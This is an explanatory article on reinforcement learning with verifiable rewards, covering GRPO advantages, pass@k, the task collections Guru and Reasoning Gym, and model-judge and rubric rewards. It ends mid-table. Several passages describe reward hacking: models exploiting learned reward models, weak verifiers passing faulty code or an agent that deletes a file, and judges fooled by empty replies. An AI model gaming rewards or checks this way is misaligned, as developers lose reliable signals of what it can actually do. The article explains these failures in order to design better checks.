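# Which reasoning tasks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards covers, and what models learn from them

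## What is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method for training a language model on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a problem several times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers use it late in training, on models that have already learned to write by predicting text. It suits mathematics, programming and a growing range of other tasks. In 2025 it became a standard step in building reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

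### The training loop

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of finding the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model writes its solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It picks each token partly by chance, so two attempts can differ considerably. The training software collects a group of complete attempts, called rollouts. Published runs use groups of 8, 16 or 64.

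A program called the verifier then checks each rollout. The model conventionally puts its final answer in a typeset box, so the verifier only has to extract the number and compare it with 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, the verifier runs the model's code against tests. Lambert's example is a function for the Fibonacci numbers, which must return 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. Developers commonly give a reward of 1 only if the code passes every test, though some give partial credit.

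Finally, the algorithm updates the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. It calculates how each parameter affects the probability of the tokens in each rollout, then changes the parameters slightly to make the better rollouts more probable and the worse ones less probable. The loop then repeats with other problems, and eventually with the same ones.

This loop never gives the model a worked solution. The model learns only from its own attempts and their marks, so the method needs many attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its first reasoning models, describes training the model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question. The run therefore used more than five million rollouts.

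Two safeguards keep updates from damaging a model that already works. One limits how much a single update can improve the training objective by changing a rollout's probability. The other is a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. Researchers measure this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two probability distributions differ.

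### Verifiers and reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older and better-known way to train a chatbot by reinforcement. In RLHF, the score comes from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict human preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit the reward model so that the difference between the two scores predicts which response people chose. Under the usual formula, people should prefer a response that scores 3 to one that scores 1 about 88% of the time.

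A reward model can score qualities that no simple program can check, such as whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear. But it only approximates human judgment, and reinforcement learning is very good at finding its errors. Liu and colleagues warn that the trained model may exploit those errors without getting better at what people wanted. DeepSeek had seen models "hack" learned reward models (score well without doing the job) in large training runs, so it used none for *DeepSeek-R1*'s reasoning tasks. It kept reward models for helpfulness and safety, but used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer exposure could lead to the same problem.

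In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The verifier alone did better, and the combination gave noisier results. This was one experiment on easy arithmetic, so the result may not hold for tasks where answers are harder to check.

A verifier checks less of a solution than a reward model does, and it can have faults too. In the primes example, it checks only the boxed number, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out earns the same 1 as a flawless one. This is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, whereas a process reward also depends on the steps that lead there. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) drew the distinction in these terms. It also uses "verifier" as another name for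 a learned reward model, so the word in older papers can mean nearly the opposite of what it means in RLVR.

### Scoring attempts against each other

The algorithm compares each reward of 0 or 1 with an estimate of how well the model usually does on the problem, so that a first success is reinforced strongly and the hundredth in a row changes nothing. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm in RLHF, trains another network to supply that estimate. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead uses the average reward across a group of the model's answers to the same problem. PPO's extra network is typically as large as the model in training, so dropping it roughly halves the memory and computation, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026). *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*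 (2026) calls GRPO "a natural default" for RLVR.

GRPO turns each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Training makes a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. With an outcome reward, every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, including those in wrong or pointless steps.

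Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and gets 2 right. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is the square root of mean × (1 − mean), here √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages of the two correct attempts add up to 3.46, and those of the six wrong attempts cancel this exactly. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives a quicker way to calculate a correct attempt's advantage, as the square root of the number of wrong attempts divided by the number of correct ones, here √(6/2) ≈ 1.73.

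The same arithmetic for other groups of 8 looks like this:

| Correct attempts | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | none | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none |

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved that in an idealised version of GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards and the KL penalty, the model's probability of success settles above the reference model's. The theorem is about the chance of earning the reward, and does not guarantee sound reasoning or better results on new problems.

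### Why a useful problem is one the model sometimes solves

The top and bottom rows of the table matter most for choosing training problems. If all 8 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is 0, and the group contributes nothing to the update except the pull of the KL penalty. The same happens if all 8 succeed. (The standard deviation is also 0 in these cases, so the formula would divide zero by zero. Implementations simply set the advantage to 0.)

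How often this happens depends on the pass rate, the share of the model's attempts at a problem that are correct. If the pass rate is p and the group has G rollouts, the chance that all the rewards agree is p^G + (1 − p)^G. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) note in *Goldilocks RL* that this chance is lowest at p = 1/2. With 8 rollouts, fewer than 1 group in 100 is wasted at a pass rate of 50%, compared with about 92 in 100 at a pass rate of 1%. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that at any pass rate from 20% to 80%, at least 83.2% of groups contain both a success and a failure.

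In practice the waste can be very large. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that in an ordinary GRPO run with groups of 8 on MATH, a set of competition problems, 58.77% of the 16,882 training steps produced groups with identical rewards. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. A likely reason is that as a model improves, it consistently solves problems it used to solve only some of the time, so a problem set that suited it at the start becomes too easy.

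Developers can discard the useless groups or avoid generating them. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open training system that discards them and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of problems that the model solved in some attempts but not all. The discarded rollouts still use compute. Mahrooghi and colleagues instead trained a small helper model to predict which problems would produce mixed results, and picked those before generating any rollouts. On a pool of more than 3 million mathematics problems, all five models they tested, of roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters, were more accurate than with plain GRPO after the same number of training steps. Qwen2.5-7B reached 52.6% on held-out problems, compared with 48.3% with plain GRPO.

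Neither remedy helps with problems that the model never solves, which *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the dead zone. In that paper, a model trained with plain GRPO solved only about 35% of a set of hard problems at least once in 16 tries.

The formula itself is disputed. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation creates a "difficulty bias", because it enlarges the advantages most for very easy and very hard problems. In the table, the lone success in a group of 8 gets a weight of +2.65, even if it was a lucky guess. The remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing, and *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open family of models, adopts it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) goes further and says the original formula gives the most weight to problems the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, and very little to those it solves about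 half the time. That is true of the lone success or failure in a 7–1 group, but not of the group as a whole. The sizes of all eight advantages add up to 8 for an even split and about 5.3 for a 7–1 split. Without the division, the totals are 4 and 1.75. Evenly split groups therefore carry the most weight either way, and dropping the division raises their total from about 1.5 times that of a 7–1 group to about 2.3 times.

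### pass@1 and pass@k

Studies of RLVR report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For one problem with pass rate p and independent attempts, pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@1 and pass@k can be very far apart. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds is about 72% (1 − 0.99^128). With only 8 attempts, it is under 8%. This matters for training on hard problems because a group of rollouts has a success to reinforce only if at least one of them is right. The chance of that is pass@k with k set to the group size.

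*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) popularized pass@k using Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. The second result depends on having a way to tell which of the 100 programs works, which the unit tests provided here.

Chen and colleagues show that estimating the pass rate from a few attempts and putting it into the formula gives a biased estimate of pass@k. They instead draw n attempts, where n is larger than k (they use n = 200), and count the c correct ones. They then compute the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n would include a correct one, which is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

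Averages over a whole benchmark can be misleading too. If a model always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others, its pass@1 and pass@128 are both 1%. With the same pass@1, pass@128 reaches 72% only if the model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on each attempt.

### Early history

Researchers were rewarding language models for checkable answers before the method was named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert traces it back to the self-taught reasoner (STaR) of 2022, which learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer. In February 2024 *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO and used it on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, but the scores came from a learned reward model, not a verifier. Lambert and colleagues introduced the name RLVR that November. They used a verifier but trained with PPO, on about 30,000 prompts from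 GSM8K, MATH and instructions with checkable constraints. By Lambert's account the name was going to be "RL with Ground Truth rewards", which fits mathematics but not programming, where many different programs can pass the same tests. Their gains were modest, with the 8-billion-parameter model going from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K. By then OpenAI had previewed o1, which Lambert counts with DeepSeek's R1 as the first successes of this type of training. In January 2025 *DeepSeek-R1* combined GRPO with rule-based checking and applied them directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been pre-trained, which means it had learned by predicting text. For R1-Zero, the company skipped the usual intermediate step of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

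Somebody still has to choose the problems, even though a result like that makes the method look almost automatic. Which kinds of task can supply the rewards? How hard should the problems be, and how should difficulty be measured when the same problem can be trivial for one model and too hard for another to solve? Does a model learn a way of reasoning that carries over to other work, or does it only get better at the tasks it practised on?

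## Which reasoning tasks are models trained on?

Most published training problems come from mathematics and programming. Since 2025, developers have added science questions, logic puzzles, questions about tables, formal proofs and tasks that involve using software tools. A task is usable only if a computer can check the result, so the type of check is a good way to sort tasks.

Two public collections contain most of the main types of reasoning task. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Guru, a fixed set of about 92,000 problems. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) introduces a library of more than 100 programs that generate problems on demand.

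### Matching a stored answer

The simplest check compares the model's final answer with a stored one. Cheng and colleagues give an example from the 2024 AIME. Jen picks four numbers from 1 to 10, and a lottery then draws four. She wins a prize if at least two of her numbers are drawn, and the grand prize if all four are. The task is to find the probability that she won the grand prize, given that she won a prize. Of the 210 possible draws, 115 win a prize, including the one that wins the grand prize, so the probability is 1/115. Contestants must give the sum of the numerator and denominator, so the stored answer is 116. AIME answers are always whole numbers from 0 to 999, which makes them easy to check, both for machines that mark pupils' answer sheets and for verifiers.

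Other answers are harder to match, because the same number can be written as 1/2, 0.5 or 2/4. Guru's verifier for mathematics therefore includes a program that recognises equivalent expressions. The same verifier handles questions about tables, such as how much faster sales grew in one region than in another. The model must find the right cells under several levels of headings and do the calculation, but its answer is still a number or a short phrase.

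Guru also has what Cheng and colleagues call simulation problems, in which the model predicts the output of a short Python program without running it. Running the program produces the answers, so nobody has to write them. In some of the problems, the model instead gets the output and has to find an input that would produce it. Exact matching is a poor check for those. If a program returns the length of a word, "cat" and "dog" both give 3, but a model that answers "dog" gets no reward if the stored input is "cat".

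Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to match and to get right by luck. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, so a group of 8 guesses has a 90% chance of including at least one correct answer, which GRPO then reinforces. Developers disagree about whether to use these questions. The mix of 93,244 tasks that the chipmaker Nvidia put together for its model Nemotron 3 Nano includes multiple-choice science questions, according to *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026). Cheng and colleagues removed multiple-choice and true-or-false questions from Guru's science problems. The developers of Pistis, a group of models that reason about images as well as text, rewrote their multiple-choice questions as open questions, according to the *Pistis Technical Report* (2026). They also removed questions that ask for a proof, which have no short answer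 to match.

### Running code against tests

For programming problems, the verifier runs the model's program and checks what it does. In another of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a contestant with a rating of 1255 enters four programming contests. Division 2 contests change only ratings between 1200 and 2399, and Division 1 contests change only ratings between 1600 and 2799. The program must read the four results and print the final rating, 2728.

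Guru runs each program on up to 8 such tests, with limits of 30 seconds and 10 gigabytes of memory, and gives a reward of 1 only if the program passes them all. This check accepts any program that works, but it also accepts a faulty one if the tests miss the fault. For example, a program that wrongly treats 2399 as outside Division 2's range would still print 2728 here, because the contestant's rating is never exactly 2399. More tests make such misses less likely, and the programming problems in Nvidia's mix have up to 50 each.

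Developers now use the same check to train models to repair real software. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's report on a larger model in the same family, describes how. The training software starts an isolated copy of a software project and gives the model a problem reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model reads files, runs commands and edits the code over many turns. The verifier then runs tests on the result and returns 1 or 0. These attempts take much longer than ordinary ones, so Nvidia trains on them in a separate stage to avoid holding up the other tasks.

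### Checking a solution against the rules

A logic puzzle comes with rules that a program can apply directly. One of Reasoning Gym's puzzles takes place on an island of sages, who always tell the truth, and fools, who always lie. Zoey says that Riley is a fool. Riley says that at least one of them is a sage. If Zoey were a sage, Riley would be a fool who had just said something true, which is impossible. So Zoey is a fool and Riley is a sage. With two people there are only four combinations, so a solver (a program that searches for solutions) can try them all.

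When a puzzle has only one solution, a verifier can match the model's answer against a stored one instead of applying the rules. Guru's logic problems rely on this. To make a "zebra puzzle", in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives where and owns what, Cheng and colleagues fill in a table at random and then generate clues that are true of it. For ordering puzzles, they start from a random order of up to 50 objects and keep a small set of clues that only that order satisfies. The verifier compares the model's answer with the original table or order, item by item.

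Other puzzles have several correct answers, and a verifier that compares responses with only one of them will mark the rest wrong. In one such puzzle, the model must find the shortest route between two points on a grid with blocked cells. The answer for Reasoning Gym's sample grid is "up, right, right", but larger grids often have several shortest routes. A program can follow the model's moves to check that they are legal and reach the target, but it also needs a solver to check whether a shorter route exists.

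Rule checkers also work for tasks other than puzzles. Some tasks in Nvidia's training mix require output in JSON, a structured text format, and the rules specify which fields it must contain and what type of value goes in each.

### Checking a proof

Proofs need a different tool, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may have almost no lines in common. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. The training software supplies a theorem in Lean, such as that the sum of two even numbers is even, and the model writes the proof. The model might write the first number as a + a and the second as b + b, so their sum is (a + b) + (a + b), which is even by definition. Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions or previously checked theorems. The verifier must also reject proofs containing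 "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step, because Lean only issues a warning about those.

This is a much stricter check than matching a final answer, but it costs more to set up, because somebody has to translate each problem into Lean first. A mistake in the translation is also dangerous, as the model can then earn the reward by proving something other than what the original problem asked. Nvidia added an environment for formal proofs with Nemotron 3 Super. (An environment is a set of tasks together with the software that runs and checks them.)

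### Checking what an agent has done

An agent is a model that acts through software, for example by clicking buttons or updating a database. Its task may not produce an answer to compare, so the verifier inspects the state of the system afterwards. *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer through its screen, requires at minimum that the reward be 0 for the starting state and 1 for a correctly finished state.

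Suppose the task is to rename report.txt to final.txt. A verifier that only checks whether final.txt exists would also reward an agent that deleted the report and created an empty file with the new name. UI-Mate's developers generate tasks and verifiers automatically, then use a second stage to test whether each verifier matches its instruction and repair those that don't.

Building a task's environment is harder than writing the check for its result. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, describes software that builds environments automatically. For each of more than 20 domains, the software writes over 60 tools and the databases behind them. It picks a sequence of tools that works, fills in the data those tools need, and writes a task that the sequence solves, with criteria for judging the result. It then adds more tools to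 make the task harder, so that each environment has at least 20. Adding tools carelessly can make the databases inconsistent, in which case a correct sequence of actions fails and the model is penalised for it. The software therefore adds a tool only when everything that tool depends on is already in place.

### The contents of Guru

Cheng and colleagues started with about 685,000 problems from existing datasets and their own puzzle generators. They removed duplicates and faulty problems, then filtered by difficulty, which left about 92,000.

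| Domain | Typical problem | Check | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Competition question with a short answer | Match, allowing for notation | 54,400 |
| Programming | Write a Python program to a specification | Run up to 8 tests | 18,100 |
| Logic | Zebra puzzles, orderings, paths through graphs, coloured grids | Match every item of the solution | 6,300 |
| Tables | Calculate something from one or more tables | Same as mathematics | 6,100 |
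| Simulation | Predict a program's output, or find its input | Exact match | 3,700 |
| Science | University-level physics, chemistry or biology | A small model compares the answers | 3,600 |

Mathematics and programming make up almost four-fifths of the corpus, partly because two large sets of other problems shrank by more than 98%, for different reasons. These were the largest source, a set of 232,000 science questions, and the set of 227,000 that the simulation problems came from.

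The problem with the science questions was quality, so Cheng and colleagues kept only advanced questions in three subjects. They dropped those that demanded extreme numerical precision, because rounding made the rewards unreliable. The answers also vary so much in wording that the verifier has to be a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its judgments are noisy, so the researchers filtered science more strictly than anything else. For simulation, they filtered a random sample of about 12,000 problems. They could have used many more, so the shares in the table partly reflect choices about balance and don't measure how many problems were available.

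Many mathematics datasets contain the same problems because they draw on the same past competitions. Removing duplicates cut the number of mathematics problems in Guru by 27%. Adding up the advertised sizes of several mathematics datasets will therefore overstate how many different problems they contain.

### Why mathematics and programming came first

Cheng and colleagues say most research stayed with mathematics and programming because people had already collected many problems and the answers were easy to check. Competition organisers had spent decades writing mathematics problems with short, unambiguous answers, and programming sites already had tests for judging their users' code. Logic puzzles are just as easy to check, but someone had to write programs to generate them.

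Another likely reason is that the models were already fairly good at these subjects, so GRPO had some successes to reinforce from the start. The text that models first learn to predict contains far more mathematics and code than zebra puzzles.

The cost of checking answers also matters. *What Broke & Why*, a book of practical lessons on this kind of training, notes that a program returns the same score every time, almost instantly and for nearly nothing. This is true of comparing two numbers and mostly true of running a short program, but much less true of checking repairs to a software project, where every attempt needs its own isolated copy of the code.

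Since then, new tasks have been added as tools for checking them became available. In 2025, Guru and Reasoning Gym broadened the range of single-question tasks. The 2026 reports put more weight on agents, and Nvidia's report describes agent skills as the main emphasis of Nemotron 3 Super's training.

### Reasoning Gym's generators

A fixed dataset eventually runs out, and a model may already have seen its problems. Reasoning Gym avoids this by using programs that generate new problems. One of the simplest fills a square grid with random digits, which the model must list in a clockwise spiral from the top left corner. For a grid with the rows 3 1 3, 2 4 9 and 1 0 8, the answer is 3 1 3 9 8 0 1 2 4. The program computes the answer when it creates the problem. The difficulty is adjustable, and Stojanovski and colleagues use grids with sides of 2 to 10 for the easy version and 25 to 50 for the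 hard one.

Other settings change the structure of a problem, such as how many steps a proof needs, or its presentation, such as the names of the people in a puzzle. Researchers can therefore make problems longer without changing anything else, which is almost impossible with questions from old exams.

The library has 102 generators in ten categories. The largest categories are algorithms (32), games (18) and "cognition" (14), a mixed group of pattern and perception tasks. Arithmetic has 11 and logic has 7. At least one generator must eventually repeat problems, although Stojanovski and colleagues write that no two generated problems are identical. With its default settings, the prime factor generator uses numbers from 2 to 1,000, so it has only 999 different questions.

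Generators are hard to write for subjects that depend on extensive knowledge or creativity, and the original library contains only text problems that the model answers in a single turn. *TRON* (2026) has since extended the idea to images, with 520 programs that each draw an image, generate a question about it and check the answer, at several levels of difficulty.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish full lists of the tasks they use to train their leading models. Most public information about large training runs comes from companies that release their models' parameters, and even they vary in how much they reveal.

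Nvidia's lists are among the most detailed. It trained Nemotron 3 Super on 21 environments and 37 datasets, which cover mathematics with and without a Python tool, formal proofs, programming, science, following instructions, long documents, conversations that involve tools, work in a computer terminal, and Reasoning Gym. Some have little to do with reasoning, such as the two about safety, one meant to reduce needless refusals and the other to help the model resist attempts to get around its rules. Nvidia trained on everything together because training on one environment at a time made the model much worse at other things. Its list doesn't include the number of problems from each domain.

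Later reports from Nvidia add more kinds of tasks. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (June 2026) lists office work, web search and "inductive and transductive reasoning" among its targets. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes 2,847 training problems from past Olympiad-level competitions, each with a program to evaluate the answer. It also describes an environment for financial research. Nvidia now uses both verifiers and reward models in the same stage, sending each attempt to one or the other depending on the task.

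Releasing the training data is more useful than describing it, but a release can be incomplete. The data mix for Nemotron 3 Nano was released without its mathematics prompts, and *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, which used the mix, had to restore 22,056 of them from the original datasets. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a more complete release, with data mixtures, training code and a copy of the model from every major stage. However, its reinforcement learning stage concentrates on following instructions, so the release provides limited information about reasoning tasks.

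Meituan's report gives more detail about where tasks come from. Its researchers could collect programming tasks because many hard ones already existed, but they found few suitable tasks for web search and general tool use and had to create them. To make a search question, their software links Wikipedia articles about obscure subjects into a network, picks a small part of it and writes a question that depends on several of the links. It then makes the names, dates and places vaguer so that the model cannot look them up directly. Another agent searches for alternative answers, and the question is kept only if none of them is correct.

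The environment counts in these reports are not comparable. Meituan trained on more than 10,000 environments and Nvidia on 21, but each of Meituan's generated tool environments amounts to a single task, while Nvidia counts all of Reasoning Gym as one environment. The two are much closer in the number of domains they cover, which is a better guide to variety.

Most published training recipes don't show which of their datasets mattered, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), which tests five datasets from the company Surge AI one at a time. They cover software repair, complicated instructions, long tasks with tools, professional charts and business documents. Each run starts from the same model, so any change comes from the dataset. Training on software repair raised the score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a test of the same skill, from 86.9% to 92.1%. Experiments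 like this are expensive, and none of the large training mixtures was published with a full set of them.

### Is the coverage too deductive?

One criticism of these collections is that they mostly exercise deductive reasoning, in which the problem supplies the facts and rules and the model works out what follows. People also reason by induction, inferring a rule from examples, and by abduction, looking for the best explanation of what they have observed.

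Reasoning Gym has problems of both kinds. In one, the model is given three rows of digits before and after a change, and must work out that everything moved three places to the left. In another, it is told which combinations of objects switch on a detector, and must decide whether a new combination would too. But only 2 of the 102 generators are in the induction category, and counting all 14 cognition tasks as well would bring the total to just 16. In Guru, the problems about inferring a rule from coloured grids numbered about 4,800 before the difficulty filter, so they make up at most 5% of the final corpus. Even if every simulation problem ran backwards from output to input and was counted too, the share would be below 10%.

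The criticism is therefore fair about proportions, at least for these two collections. It is weaker as a claim about how models reason during training, because the form of a question does not determine how a model solves it. A sudoku's single solution follows from its rules, but a model may find it by trying numbers and backing out of dead ends. In competition mathematics, it often helps to look for a pattern in small cases first. The newest mixtures have also moved toward induction, as Nemotron 3 Ultra's list shows, although Nvidia does not say what share of the mixture it makes up.

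One practical reason for the imbalance is that a deductive problem can guarantee a single correct answer, whereas in an inductive problem several rules usually fit the same examples. The sequence 2, 4, 8 continues with 16 if each number doubles, and with 14 if the gaps grow by two. A verifier that accepts only 16 will reject 14, which is also a sensible answer, so whoever writes the problem has to add examples until only one reasonable rule is left. *What Broke & Why* advises developers to make tasks checkable whenever possible, and admits that most of its own tasks were chosen partly because they could be checked. All of these collections favour problems with one definite answer, whether or not those are the most useful ones to practise.

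## How is the method extended to answers that no program can check?

Researchers either have a language model check the answer or rebuild the task so that it contains something exact to check. A medical question in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this is necessary. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula multiplies his base deficit (a measure of how acidic the blood has become, here 40) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). Correcting the whole deficit at once is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq. A program that searches for "150 mEq" would reject "150 mmol", which is the same dose, and accept "150 mEq every hour", which adds up to four times the recommended dose.

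### Comparing the answer with a reference

The smallest change is to keep the reference answer and have a second language model judge whether the response agrees with it, as Guru does for science questions. The developer has to supply a reference answer for every question and a judge that uses little enough compute to run on every rollout.

Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, show the judge the question, the reference and the last line of the response, and ask for a one-word verdict. The reward can be 1 for yes and 0 for no. They also tried a soft reward, the probability that the judge gives to "yes", which *Generative Verifiers* (2024) had already used to score solutions. For the bicarbonate question, with made-up numbers, a judge might give "150 mmol" 0.98, "100 to 150 mEq" 0.6 and "780 mEq" 0.02. A yes-or-no reward would probably treat the first two alike.

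Su and colleagues tested this on Chinese school mathematics and on college exam questions in subjects such as medicine, law and economics. Only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the exam questions had single numerical answers that a rule could check. To judge answers with less compute, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 160,000 verdicts from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with different rewards. Its score on the exam questions rose from 15.0% to 24.2% with rule-based rewards, 27.3% with yes-or-no verdicts and 31.2% with soft ones. But the advantage of soft verdicts disappeared with one of the three training algorithms, and on mathematics the two kinds of verdict did about equally well.

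The judge's advantage over rules increased with more training data. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, the exam score rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the judge but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with rules.

One weakness is that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also marked the tests, so a model that had learned to exploit its quirks would score well for the wrong reason. Its verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's, and the July 2026 version of Su and colleagues' paper reports high agreement between strong models and human evaluators. This makes the gains more believable, but agreement on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee agreement on answers from a model trained to score well with that judge.

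In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a smaller judge, with 1.5 billion parameters, that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It accepts "4.9 N·m" when the reference answer is "4.9 J", which is the same amount of energy, while their rule-based checker rejects it. They collected about 230,000 short-answer questions from the web. Training on these questions raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 51.6% to 62.8%.

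That result doesn't show how much the judge contributed, because the comparison is with an untrained model. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) provide a closer comparison in *RLPR*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with rule-based rewards on questions from the same collection, and it averaged 52.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for the General-Reasoner model of the same size. A judge probably helps more when the reference answers are long and untidy. Su and colleagues' mathematics reference answers averaged 34 to 54 words, whereas Ma and colleagues had selected questions with short, clear answers.

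Model judges can also accept a reply that contains no answer, even when they have the reference answer to compare it with. Zhao, Liu and Yu (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges accepted replies such as "Solution" up to 80% of the time, and trained a new judge that almost never did.

### Using the model's own probabilities

RLPR, a method from Yu and colleagues, bases the reward on the probability that the model being trained assigns to the reference answer after its own reasoning. The developer supplies only questions and reference answers, and no separate judge is needed.

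The model writes its reasoning and an answer. The software replaces that answer with the reference answer and runs the text through the model to get the probability of each token in the reference answer. It averages these probabilities, then subtracts the average probability that the model gives the same tokens without any reasoning. The reward is the difference, or 0 if the difference is negative.

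Suppose the reference is "150 mEq" and, for simplicity, that it has two tokens. Without reasoning, the model gives "150" a probability of 0.10 and "mEq" 0.90, an average of 0.50. After the model explains why a partial dose is safer, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.96, an average of 0.88. The reward is the increase in the average, 0.38. If the reasoning instead recommends the full 780 mEq, the probabilities might be 0.04 and 0.96, which average 0.50, so the reward is zero. Subtracting the average without reasoning removes the credit for the unit, which is easy to guess in every case. A response that gives the right dose with no reasoning also gets zero reward.

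Averaging the token probabilities keeps one unlikely token from dominating the score, as it can in a product. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times larger but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. When Yu and colleagues used the likelihood of the whole reference instead of the average, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of problems that require applying theorems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

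*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) describes a similar method, VeriFree, which does maximise the probability of the whole reference answer. The paper reports that VeriFree matches or beats training with a model judge. In Yu and colleagues' reproduction on Qwen2.5-7B, VeriFree averaged 49.4%, behind General-Reasoner's 52.0%. The original experiments used newer Qwen3 models, which may explain some of the disagreement.

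With Qwen, RLPR averaged 53.6%, only a point above rule-based rewards. With Llama 3.1 8B the lead was larger, at 42.3% to 38.5%. The gain on Qwen is surprisingly small given how much more accurate RLPR's reward was. Yu and colleagues had people mark sampled responses, then calculated how often each method scored a correct response above a wrong one. On general questions, the rules did so 61% of the time, where chance is 50%, and General-Reasoner's judge did so 69% of the time. RLPR's reward beat that judge by at least 20%. The gain was probably small because the rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, which wastes useful attempts but seldom reinforces a wrong one.

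RLPR can reward a wrong answer because its reward calculation leaves out the model's own final answer. If the reasoning makes the reference answer, 150, likely but the model then writes 780, the attempt still earns the reward, and training reinforces all of it, including the 780. Long reference answers also cause problems because many of their tokens reflect a choice of wording rather than the substance of the answer.

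### Grading against a list of criteria

A good answer to the bicarbonate question should do more than state the dose. Gunjal and colleagues therefore use rubrics, lists of criteria written for a single question. They had GPT-4o and o3-mini write the rubrics from reference answers, for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, checks each response against its rubric. In the most literal version, the reward is the combined weight of the criteria the response meets, divided by the weight of all the criteria.

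The table shows how two responses to the bicarbonate question score on its rubric. One is only "Give 150 mEq over four hours." The other applies the formula to the patient's figures, then recommends all 780 mEq.

| Criterion, shortened | Weight | "150 mEq" alone | 780 mEq with working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | yes | no |
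| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | no | no |
| Shows the sum comes to 780, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | no | no |
| Uses the patient's data correctly | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Says the base deficit calls for caution | 0.3 | no | no |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | no | no |
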